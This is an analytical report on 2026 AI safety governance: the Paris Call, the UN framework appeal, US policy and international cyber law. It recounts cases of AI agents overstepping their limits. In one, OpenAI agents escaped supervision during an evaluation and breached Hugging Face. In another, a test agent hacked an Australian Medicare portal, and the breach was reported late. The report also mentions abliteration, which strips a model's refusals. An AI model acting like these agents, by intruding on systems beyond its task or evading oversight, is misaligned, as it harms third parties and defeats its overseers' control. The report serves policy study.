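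The secret may not last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese laboratory makes the same discovery, secrecy will mainly keep the details from the people who need to defend themselves. The companies made a related argument for their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

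Vague warnings also caused harm. Anthropic had published an unrelated and impractical attack on a newer type of encryption on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was while cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to end this confusion. A day later, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios report that made the danger sound more serious again. If the companies needed more computing power to break encryption, that would explain why they saw no immediate threat, but it would also mean that the threat grows as computing becomes cheaper.

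Axios also compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". This secrecy is a reason for wider disclosure, even if the mathematics stays secret. A government can explain who makes the decisions, what rules they follow and which allies it consults without helping anyone break a code.

Security researchers often handle such conflicts by telling the affected parties first and publishing after a fixed delay. States have also accepted a cyber norm that encourages responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. American officials could similarly give the names of the affected algorithms to more allied agencies in confidence. Each new recipient would make a leak more likely, but the names alone would reveal much less than the method. The companies gave no date in their statement for publishing the names or the method.

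## The 2026 Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's appeal

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron had arranged. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. The signers promised to test models, share warnings and be able to shut models down, but they attached conditions to much of this and set no deadlines. Guterres wanted independent oversight but did not specify who would provide it. Neither he nor Macron appears to have cited a particular attack as a reason. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, and between the two events President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that his country opposed robust regulation of AI.

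### Signers and absentees

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that they included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first list of signers.

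| Group | Signers on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
| Research and civil society groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The declaration stayed open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Neither government explained the difference. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026).

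The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, and none of them appears to have given a public reason. The United States probably chose not to sign, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined the discussions. Meta's absence may reflect its general view of AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Meta and Nvidia among those who want to develop AI at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. Google's absence is harder to explain because it had signed OpenAI's August letter on cyber defence.

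Only a few of the companies that signed compete to build the most capable AI models. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes AI videos, and Hugging Face mainly distributes other developers' models. The two signers with the strongest models, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American, but the US government, which is best placed to supervise them, did not sign. The Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models did not sign either.

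### What the signers promised

The signers said that the risks are global because companies develop and sell frontier models across borders, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. They also wanted people to adopt AI with confidence and companies to have "legal certainty". The declaration therefore partly aims to increase AI sales, which helps explain why so many companies could accept it.

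They presented it as a continuation of earlier efforts, including voluntary safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. They also cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than 20 countries made on 21 September. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

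| Subject | What the signers wrote | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | They are committed to establishing one | Promise without a date |
| Results of evaluations | They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Promise, but nobody defines "non-sensitive" |
| Safety standards | They will ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Promise that depends on each country's standards |
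| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Conditional |
| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to stop models within their control | Promise, with no rule on when to use them |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments recognise the need for clear laws | No promise to pass one |
| Alerts about serious incidents | They are committed to sharing information and see value in better reporting | General promise, no specific duty to report |
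| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels | Promise without a date |
| Deadlines, common risk limits, penalties, a supervisory body | Nothing | Missing |

The promise on outside testing has the most conditions. Testing should happen "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer can keep the arrangements it already has. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face breach but limited them to the events of one week in July, and it could do the same again without breaking this promise.

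A separate passage on safety standards is much stricter. The signers promised to comply with the standards of national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". If a government demands outside testing, a company that signed has agreed to accept it. But the promise requires nothing in a country that has no such standards. France or Canada can set conditions for models sold there, but supervising a test inside a laboratory in California would be much harder for them, and the breach began with such a test.

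The shutdown promise is more relevant to the July events than most of the declaration, because it explicitly covers training and internal use. Many AI rules apply only once a company offers a model to customers, and OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation. But OpenAI already had a way to stop them and decided on 27 June not to use it, so a shutdown switch would have changed little without a rule on when to use it.

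Developers also recognised the importance of monitoring models in real time and protecting researchers who report problems internally. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would let those researchers report problems outside their companies too. An employee who disagreed with the decision of 27 June might have used one, but it would have had to work quickly because the break-in began two weeks later.

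### Shared alerts about serious incidents

Both the victim of the July breach and the company whose models caused it signed the declaration. The signers called rapid alert systems "essential". They wanted to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other.

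The Paris Call's stated aim covers the right events. An AI control incident is presumably one in which a model escapes its developer's supervision, and the alert of 27 June could count as an early sign. But the Call only recognised "the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a victim in Hugging Face's position would still have no new point of contact.

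The call's commitments also include no procedure by which one government could verify what another government or its companies had done. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which apparently went online about an hour later, adds "verification" as a fourth. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

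The signers agreed to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and the results of stress tests. This may be the easiest of their promises to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and who contributes to it. It probably won't contain much about hacking, because companies and governments would treat a detailed account of what a model can break into as sensitive.

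### Nothing about stolen models

"Security" in the declaration's title mainly means protecting society from AI, including from attacks that people carry out with it, and hardly covers protecting AI companies from attackers. The signers did not promise to protect model weights from theft, and they did not mention distillation or foreign spies.

The passage most relevant to model theft concerns "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this risk and wanted to address it without losing the benefits of open-weight models. A thief could use the technique on a stolen model, but the passage includes no measures to prevent theft. The shutdown promise would not help after a theft either, because it covers only models within the developer's control.

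The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the earlier voluntary promises from Seoul that the signers cited, partly fill the gap. In them, companies agreed to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Nobody in Paris withdrew or strengthened that promise, though models had become far more capable in the two years since.

The omission is not very surprising given who attended. Mistral AI and Hugging Face publish or distribute weights as part of their business, and most of the governments that signed have no frontier developer to protect. They had more to gain from promises about dangerous models than from promises to guard American companies' property.

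### The attacks Macron did not mention

After the meeting, Macron wrote on X that AI was advancing quickly and that, "as we have already seen", this posed real risks to collective security (English text from Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). He did not say what he was referring to. The declaration names no incident, and no other participant appears to have cited one as a reason for it.

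Judging by the wording, the participants very probably had the Hugging Face breach in mind when they wrote about AI control incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed. Naming the breach would have embarrassed OpenAI, whose signature Macron presumably wanted, and citing the 2025 Claude campaign would have meant endorsing an accusation that China denies.

On the day of the meeting, CNN reported that France had accused Iran of a cyberattack on supermarket refrigeration systems in October, according to Open Magazine, which covers the accusation separately from the AI talks. The attackers defrosted cooling units at about 700 shops, spoiling food and causing fires. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil.

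The French government summoned Iran's ambassador and sought European sanctions. It does not seem to have cited the attack in support of the 2026 Paris Call, and the reported accusation did not concern AI. American officials had responded similarly to the Binance theft, blaming a specific party and turning to sanctions. An AI declaration would have been of little use to France against Iran because it carried no penalties.

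### "Lacks teeth", and what might supply them

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. The wording largely supports the complaint. A company that ignores the declaration faces no penalty, and without deadlines it is hard to show that a company has failed to act.

The declaration's lack of common risk limits may matter more than its lack of penalties. A common limit would define a level of danger, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended networks unaided, at which every developer has to stop or add particular safeguards. Without one, each company sets its own limit. Governments would also have trouble enforcing a declaration that doesn't define what is too dangerous.

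Macron defended the result as a shared understanding and wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility. That was an overstatement, since the United States took part in the talks and signed nothing. A better defence is that the modest terms made it easy to join. The number of governments that had joined tripled in two weeks. Binding limits might have attracted fewer governments, and perhaps neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have signed. But the 2018 Paris Call also gathered signatures quickly, and there is little evidence that it changed anyone's conduct.

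In a video message to Guterres's summit on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the declaration's principles before they could sell in a country's market, allAfrica reported. Google and Meta would find it hard to ignore this condition if the European Union adopted it. France could not impose it alone, because goods and services move freely within the EU's single market. The principles are so loose that a company could agree to them and change nothing, so the condition would work only if governments first made them more precise.

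Britain instead wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the group's presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is an attractive forum because both the United States and China belong to it. Its leaders also set a relevant precedent in 2015 by adopting the ban on stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage.

In that precedent, the leaders copied a ban that Obama and Xi had already agreed on. Britain has no such agreement between the two countries to copy, so the precedent is less encouraging than it looks. G20 leaders also act by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block a text or make it as general as the one from Paris.

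### Guterres's appeal

Guterres made his appeal in Bridgetown at the end of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados organised. He asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight.

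He gave cyberattacks as one of his reasons, saying that recent outages and attacks had exposed weaknesses in the digital systems the world depends on and that AI was making such threats worse. He did not name any of these incidents. He also mentioned systems that behaved in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", which describes OpenAI's agents well but could apply to many others.

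He based most of his case on other concerns. He argued that national protections were fragmented, AI developers were themselves raising the alarm, and governments were "playing catch-up". He spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and individuals. He thought the UN, founded after the Second World War, was poorly equipped for that change but still had the best claim to lead because every country belongs to it.

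Guterres had been making a similar argument for months, and cyberattacks seem to have strengthened an appeal he would have made anyway. At a press conference on 16 September, he called for global coordination because AI and its risks cross borders and people who build it were worried, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". In June, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned of catastrophic harm from AI acting on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

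### The oversight he proposed

Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and poorer countries would get help applying the rules. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes the starting point more modestly, as agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

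He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. But companies have a strong incentive not to disclose a near miss that nobody else has noticed, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June, so this openness probably requires a legal duty to report.

On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that companies must be accountable for AI, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks.

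Guterres did not say whether AI oversight should follow the aviation or the nuclear model, and he named no institution to carry it out. In aviation, countries agree on common standards, and national authorities certify the aircraft. In nuclear energy, international inspectors also visit sites to check that governments are keeping their commitments. The aviation model would be easier to start, but it relies on capable regulators in the few countries that build frontier models. The nuclear model would require those countries to let international inspectors into their most valuable companies.

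The UN's existing bodies could prepare such a framework but not enforce it. The scientific panel gives countries shared evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, gives them a place to discuss it. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at that meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Their participation is a strong argument for the UN as a forum, particularly compared with a declaration that began with six governments, but many of them would probably have much to learn before they could negotiate technical standards within a year.

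Guterres will not be there to see it through, because his term ends in December. His successor will inherit the one-year target.

### What small countries wanted

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in a conversation with Guterres that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale".

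Her demand for payment addresses a gap in the Paris Call, whose signers recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders but did not promise compensation. Without such laws, a small country would struggle to recover money from an American company. It would also have to prove whose agent had done the damage, which was hard even for Hugging Face.

The off switch would be less useful against an attack. It would stop people in Barbados from using a model, for instance after it began giving dangerous advice or suffered a breach, but it would not stop an agent attacking from servers abroad. Mottley wanted a switch of her own, whereas in June, when an American order led Anthropic to turn off two models for everyone, European governments feared that someone else would control the switch.

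Many of the summit's other requests concerned money and equipment. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in poorer countries. They also proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models, and Guterres proposed a global fund for the same purpose. A brief from the UN panel gave a safety reason for such investment: models can be less safe in African and Caribbean languages than in the languages their developers test most. Countries need computing power and trained staff to find these failures themselves.

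Microsoft's Brad Smith agreed by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread more quickly, especially in the global South. Microsoft sells AI, so his support for faster adoption was to be expected. Poorer countries at the summit also wanted wider access, which made it easier for companies and governments to support the appeal without agreeing on oversight. By early December, no government appeared to have opened negotiations on the framework or offered to have its companies independently evaluated under it.

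### The American position

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The Trump administration does not deny that AI is risky, but it judges a safeguard partly by whether it slows American companies in their competition with China. According to The Brussels Times, Trump brought together leading executives in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. The companies are to manage the risks, and the government avoids fixed rules that could hold them back.

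The argument about China, which resembles David Sacks's objection to mandatory tests, has some force because China signed nothing in Paris and has not publicly offered to accept common tests. But the argument also supports trying to agree on limits with China, since a limit that both countries observed would put neither behind. Trump's published remarks do not rule out such an agreement.

Self-regulation is harder to defend after July. OpenAI had every opportunity to regulate itself before the breach. It has since tightened its rules, which shows that firms can learn without a law, but it did so after another company had been harmed, and its competitors are free to adopt weaker rules.

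In June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models at short notice, so Washington evidently accepts strong intervention when American officials decide on it case by case. Trump therefore seems to object mainly to standing rules, and probably even more to rules that foreigners help write or enforce.

The 2026 Paris Call should have been fairly easy for the United States to accept, because national authorities would set the standards, developers would decide when outside testing was appropriate, and nobody could punish a breach. The US government may have disliked the references to regulation and strict compliance, or the passage on responsibility for damage across borders, which would mostly affect American companies. It could still join later under its own interpretation of the text, as it did in 2021 with the 2018 Paris Call.

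Guterres's framework conflicts with the American position much more directly, because independent evaluators would judge American models against standards negotiated with the rest of the world. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. He did not name the countries, but he surely meant the United States and China. China's state news agency reported his appeal without criticism, but that does not commit Beijing to anything. A framework without both countries could still help the others test the models they buy and claim compensation for damage, but it would give them no say in how OpenAI or Moonshot tests a model before release.

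## Which norms and laws for states apply to these attacks

States already have rules for their conduct in cyberspace, though the framework Guterres wants does not exist yet. In 2015 a UN expert group proposed eleven voluntary norms, and older binding law on matters such as sovereignty also applies to cyberspace. These rules deal fairly well with sabotage of hospitals and power grids, but offer much less against spying and the copying of technology. They also address states rather than companies, which mattered in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal. The Australian government learned of it in September, from an email to a public inbox.

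### The eleven norms

The 2015 group had members from 20 states, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by its norms. Experts from 25 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Australia, reaffirmed the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) and added guidance on each. The norms do not forbid anything that international law otherwise allows.

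| Subject | What a state should do or avoid |
|---|---|
| Stability | Cooperate with other states to make computers and networks more secure |
| Attribution | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the source |
| Territory | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| Crime and terrorism | Exchange information, assist other states and prosecute offenders |
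| Human rights | Respect privacy and freedom of expression online |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Not intentionally damage it or impair its services to the public, contrary to international law |
| Its own critical infrastructure | Protect it |
| Requests for help | Respond when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Supply chains | Help keep products trustworthy and stop malicious tools from spreading |
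| Vulnerabilities | Encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share remedies |
| Emergency response teams | Not harm another state's teams or use its own for attacks |

Under the territory norm, a state that learns of a wrongful cyber operation coming from or passing through its territory should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and stop it. The victim should notify that state, which should acknowledge the message and help establish what happened. Acknowledging the message does not count as an admission. The experts added that no government could or should monitor everything on its networks.

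An "internationally wrongful act" is a breach of international law by a state, so the wording does not strictly cover a purely private hack. The experts evidently wanted to include private hackers, because they wrote that a state should not let private actors commit such acts either. But a government that does not want to act can rely on the literal wording.

Under one norm, states should help each other investigate criminals, for example by preserving electronic evidence. Under another, they should respond to requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, though they need to offer only what they reasonably can. The experts suggested common templates for such requests. An incomplete request sent to the wrong office can cause a day's delay, which matters because OpenAI's models did most of their work at Hugging Face in less than a weekend.

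Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. The experts, who finished more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, mentioned health, energy, finance and the technical infrastructure of the internet, but not AI. Their norm against attacks covers intentional damage and interrupted services, neither of which occurs when a hacker only copies files.

The supply-chain norm matters to AI because many products contain models and software downloaded from platforms such as Hugging Face. A state that hid a back door in a popular model there would clearly violate the norm. It is less clear whether a state should stop its companies from publishing open-weight models that are good at hacking, since defenders can use the same models to find flaws. The experts also wanted governments to discuss how all states could compete and innovate "on an equal footing". China could cite that phrase against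 American restrictions on chips and models, although the experts allowed for national security in the same sentence.

Under the norm on vulnerabilities, states should encourage people to report flaws and should share information about remedies. American officials partly followed it in December 2026, when they urged a faster switch to newer encryption without naming the affected algorithms. The norm allows this, because it sets no deadline and lets states decide how much technical detail to release. It offers guidance to researchers and hired testers who find a flaw, but not to a developer whose model has already exploited one.

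### The UN forum and AI

A working group open to all UN members continued these discussions from 2021 to 2025. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, states reaffirmed the eleven norms and repeated that they could develop others over time. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with creating a worldwide directory of government contacts for cyber incidents and agreeing to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

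The forum is a permanent place for governments to discuss threats, propose norms, compare their views of the law and arrange help for countries with few specialists. It decides by consensus, so one member can block a new norm. It cannot investigate an attack, identify the culprit or award compensation.

The forum's remit includes AI as an emerging threat, and members of the earlier working group had already raised it. But the forum does not appear to have adopted anything specific on AI companies, model weights or escaped agents by early December 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not an obvious substitute, because its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. Attacks by one state on another's AI companies could easily go unaddressed in both forums.

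The directory may be more useful than the debates, since an official who discovers an attack can use it to find the right office in another country. But it connects only governments, so a company in Hugging Face's position would first have to persuade its own government to use it, and that government would have to know which country to contact.

### When a state answers for hackers

A state is legally responsible for a cyberattack if the attack is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these conditions for state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts have treated them as a largely accurate account of customary law, which is binding and arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

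A government is responsible for what its soldiers and spies do, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for what private hackers do only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopted their acts as its own.

Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because it had not been shown to have "effective control" of the operations concerned. In 1999 a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control" of an organised group. The International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, so the stricter test has more legal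 authority.

The strict test favors governments that work through contractors. If a hacking company picks its own targets and sells what it finds to an intelligence service, its acts would probably not count as the state's. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese state had sponsored the group behind the 2025 Claude campaign, but sponsorship is not a legal category and could mean anything from paying a salary to giving a direct order.

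Governments also disagree about how much evidence an accuser has to show. The United Nations experts agreed that accusations "should be substantiated" and that evidence an attack came from a country may not be enough to blame its government. China and Russia often quote this. The United States and Britain say the law does not require them to publish their evidence, and the word "should" supports their position. Still, South Korea's hesitation after the Binance theft suggests that an accuser who wants other governments to join it does better to share some evidence.

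A state injured by a breach of international law may demand that the breach stop and ask for reparation. It may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring the offending state back into compliance. Many sanctions, and all expulsions of diplomats, are unfriendly but lawful even when there has been no breach. Governments can therefore use them without proving that anyone broke international law, which is probably why they rarely try to prove it.

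### Sovereignty and spying

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, and in 2021 the experts reaffirmed that it covers the computers there. They did not settle whether a hack can violate sovereignty by itself. Britain has argued since 2018 that it cannot, and that a hack is unlawful only if it breaks a more specific rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France regards any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a breach of sovereignty. Many other governments accept that sovereignty is a rule but have not said exactly how much harm would violate it.

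The Tallinn Manual is the best-known attempt to answer such questions. About 20 legal experts wrote the first edition (2013), on cyber warfare, at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. A second edition in 2017 added peacetime operations, and work on a third began in 2021. The manual is not binding and does not represent the views of NATO or any government. It treats sovereignty as a rule that a hack can break, for instance by causing damage, disabling equipment or interfering with work that only governments do.

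They also concluded that spying in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. An agent who secretly enters a country and plugs a device into a server there to copy files may violate its sovereignty, while a colleague who copies the same files from abroad may not. This is odd for the victim, who loses the same files either way, but it reflects how states behave. Nearly all states that are able to spy do so, and few have claimed that foreign spying on them is illegal.

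Some lawyers object that states which deny their spying can hardly establish a legal right to it. That is fair, but the manual makes the narrower claim that no general rule forbids spying. Refuting that claim would require identifying such a rule.

### Due diligence

Under a due diligence rule, a state would be responsible for its own failure to stop private hackers, without proof that it controlled them. This would close much of the legal gap around such hackers. The idea draws on a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

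The Tallinn Manual considers states legally bound to exercise due diligence so that their territory is not used for cyber operations with serious consequences for other states. In its view, a government can breach this duty by failing to notice an operation it should have known about. But most of the experts involved rejected a general duty to prevent attacks that nobody had yet detected.

France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept due diligence as law in cyberspace, while the United States and Britain have said they do not see enough state practice to support a binding duty. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) describes the corresponding UN norm on territory as voluntary. UN experts wrote in 2021 that states "must not" use proxies for wrongful acts, but only "should seek to ensure" that private actors don't commit them from their territory.

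Opponents of the duty ask why states would adopt a voluntary norm if the law already required the same thing. Supporters can answer that the experts said norms and law exist side by side, so a norm does not cancel a duty. Poorer countries worry that a firm duty might expose them to claims over attacks they had no means of stopping, because attackers often rent servers in places with few investigators.

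### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime deals with individual offenders. Its members must criminalize acts such as illegal access to computers and computer fraud, and must be able to hold companies liable as well as people. They must also help one another with extradition and electronic evidence, through contacts available around the clock. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and about 70 states, including China, Russia, Britain and Australia, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there.

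The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, which had probably not happened by early December 2026. An older European convention, which the United States has joined, needed only five ratifications and took more than two years to get them.

Human rights groups and many technology companies opposed the new convention because it obliges members to share electronic evidence of any serious crime, not only hacking, and some governments treat criticism as a serious crime. Members can refuse a request they believe is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but the objectors doubt that all of them will. Security researchers also fear prosecution for testing systems without permission. The convention would help most against ordinary criminals who attack AI companies, since a government that sent the hackers is unlikely to extradite them.

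### Espionage, theft and distillation under these rules

If Chinese officials directed the Claude campaign, international law probably did not forbid most of it, though the hacking was surely a crime in the victims' countries. The hackers copied data and passwords and are not known to have damaged anything. France would call such intrusions a breach of sovereignty, but Britain would not. China's 2015 promise to the United States does not change the legal position, because it was political and not a treaty.

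The territory norm may apply to the United States in this case. Claude did most of the hands-on work, and if it ran on American servers, attacks on other countries came from or through the United States. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the authorities, which is roughly what the norm calls for. A government that knew of such a campaign and let it continue would find it much harder to claim it had followed the norm.

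No binding rule clearly forbids a state from remotely copying a company's model weights, the theft that frontier developers fear most. Lawyers would treat the weights much like any other copied file, however much the model cost to train. The original keeps working, so the theft interrupts no service. The victim's government would have a stronger case if a foreign agent had physically entered the data centre, or if the thief had also deleted or corrupted the weights. World trade rules require countries to protect trade secrets, but it is doubtful that these rules cover a state's own spying abroad, and no government appears to have brought such a case. Theft for commercial advantage would contradict the G20's 2015 statement, but the accuser would have to prove the purpose.

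A state's responsibility for distillation is harder to establish because companies do it. American agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, which does not show that the government instructed or controlled the companies. Awareness might support a claim that China breached a duty of due diligence by knowingly letting its companies cause harm abroad, but the United States disputes that this duty exists. Breaking Anthropic's terms of service also injures Anthropic and hardly violates a right of the United States as a state. The alleged use of stolen credit cards is the kind of fraud the cybercrime convention would cover if both countries joined it.

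The theft from Binance is easier to attribute, provided the FBI is right about who did it. If the hackers work for North Korea's intelligence service, they are state officials, so there is no need to apply a control test. It is harder to say which obligation North Korea broke and towards whom, since Binance is a private company with customers in many countries. No treaty directly addresses a state stealing money from a foreign company by hacking, although such theft is not espionage and no government openly defends it as normal practice.

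UN sanctions provide a stronger legal basis. Security Council resolutions require all members to freeze assets that support North Korea's weapons programmes, so a country that knowingly shelters the stolen money may break the law even if it had nothing to do with the theft. Enforcement has become harder since 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored these sanctions.

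### The Medicare portal breach

The Australian case raised many legal questions between states, while the Hugging Face breach raised few because it involved two American companies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which an agency called Services Australia runs.

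The agent got the portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

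| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
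| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The unfinished investigation was a poor reason to wait, because the Australian agency could have repaired the flaw without knowing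 why OpenAI's agent had used it.

OpenAI reported the incident too late and through a poorly chosen channel. It wrote to an address meant for members of the public who notice a weakness, and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Someone who checks that inbox expects reports of possible weaknesses rather than of intrusions that have already happened. The Australian side was also slow. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until twelve days after the email. These delays were shorter than OpenAI's and came after the damage, but they would have been serious in a live attack.

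### What the United States and OpenAI owed Australia

The United States probably owed Australia very little legally. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that an American official ordered the test or knew about it, so the breach was not an act of the United States. Even if the United States accepted due diligence as a legal duty, it would not have changed much, because the agent had finished long before anyone could have notified the government, and the harm was minor.

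Under the voluntary norms, Australia could have asked the United States to help investigate, and the United States should then have replied and made a reasonable effort to help. The norm on requests for help would also apply if Australia counts the portal as critical infrastructure, which is its own decision. Australia does not appear to have made such a request publicly, perhaps because OpenAI was already answering its questions.

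Australia's best legal argument comes from a dispute over air pollution. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged land in the American state of Washington. By analogy, a government that allows companies to run hazardous tests should make sure the tests do not harm other countries. The comparison has limits, since the smelter's fumes were a known and continuing problem, and the tribunal required serious damage and convincing proof. But the United States has known since July 2026 that AI agents under test can break into other people's systems, so a later and more harmful breach abroad would be harder to dismiss as unforeseeable.

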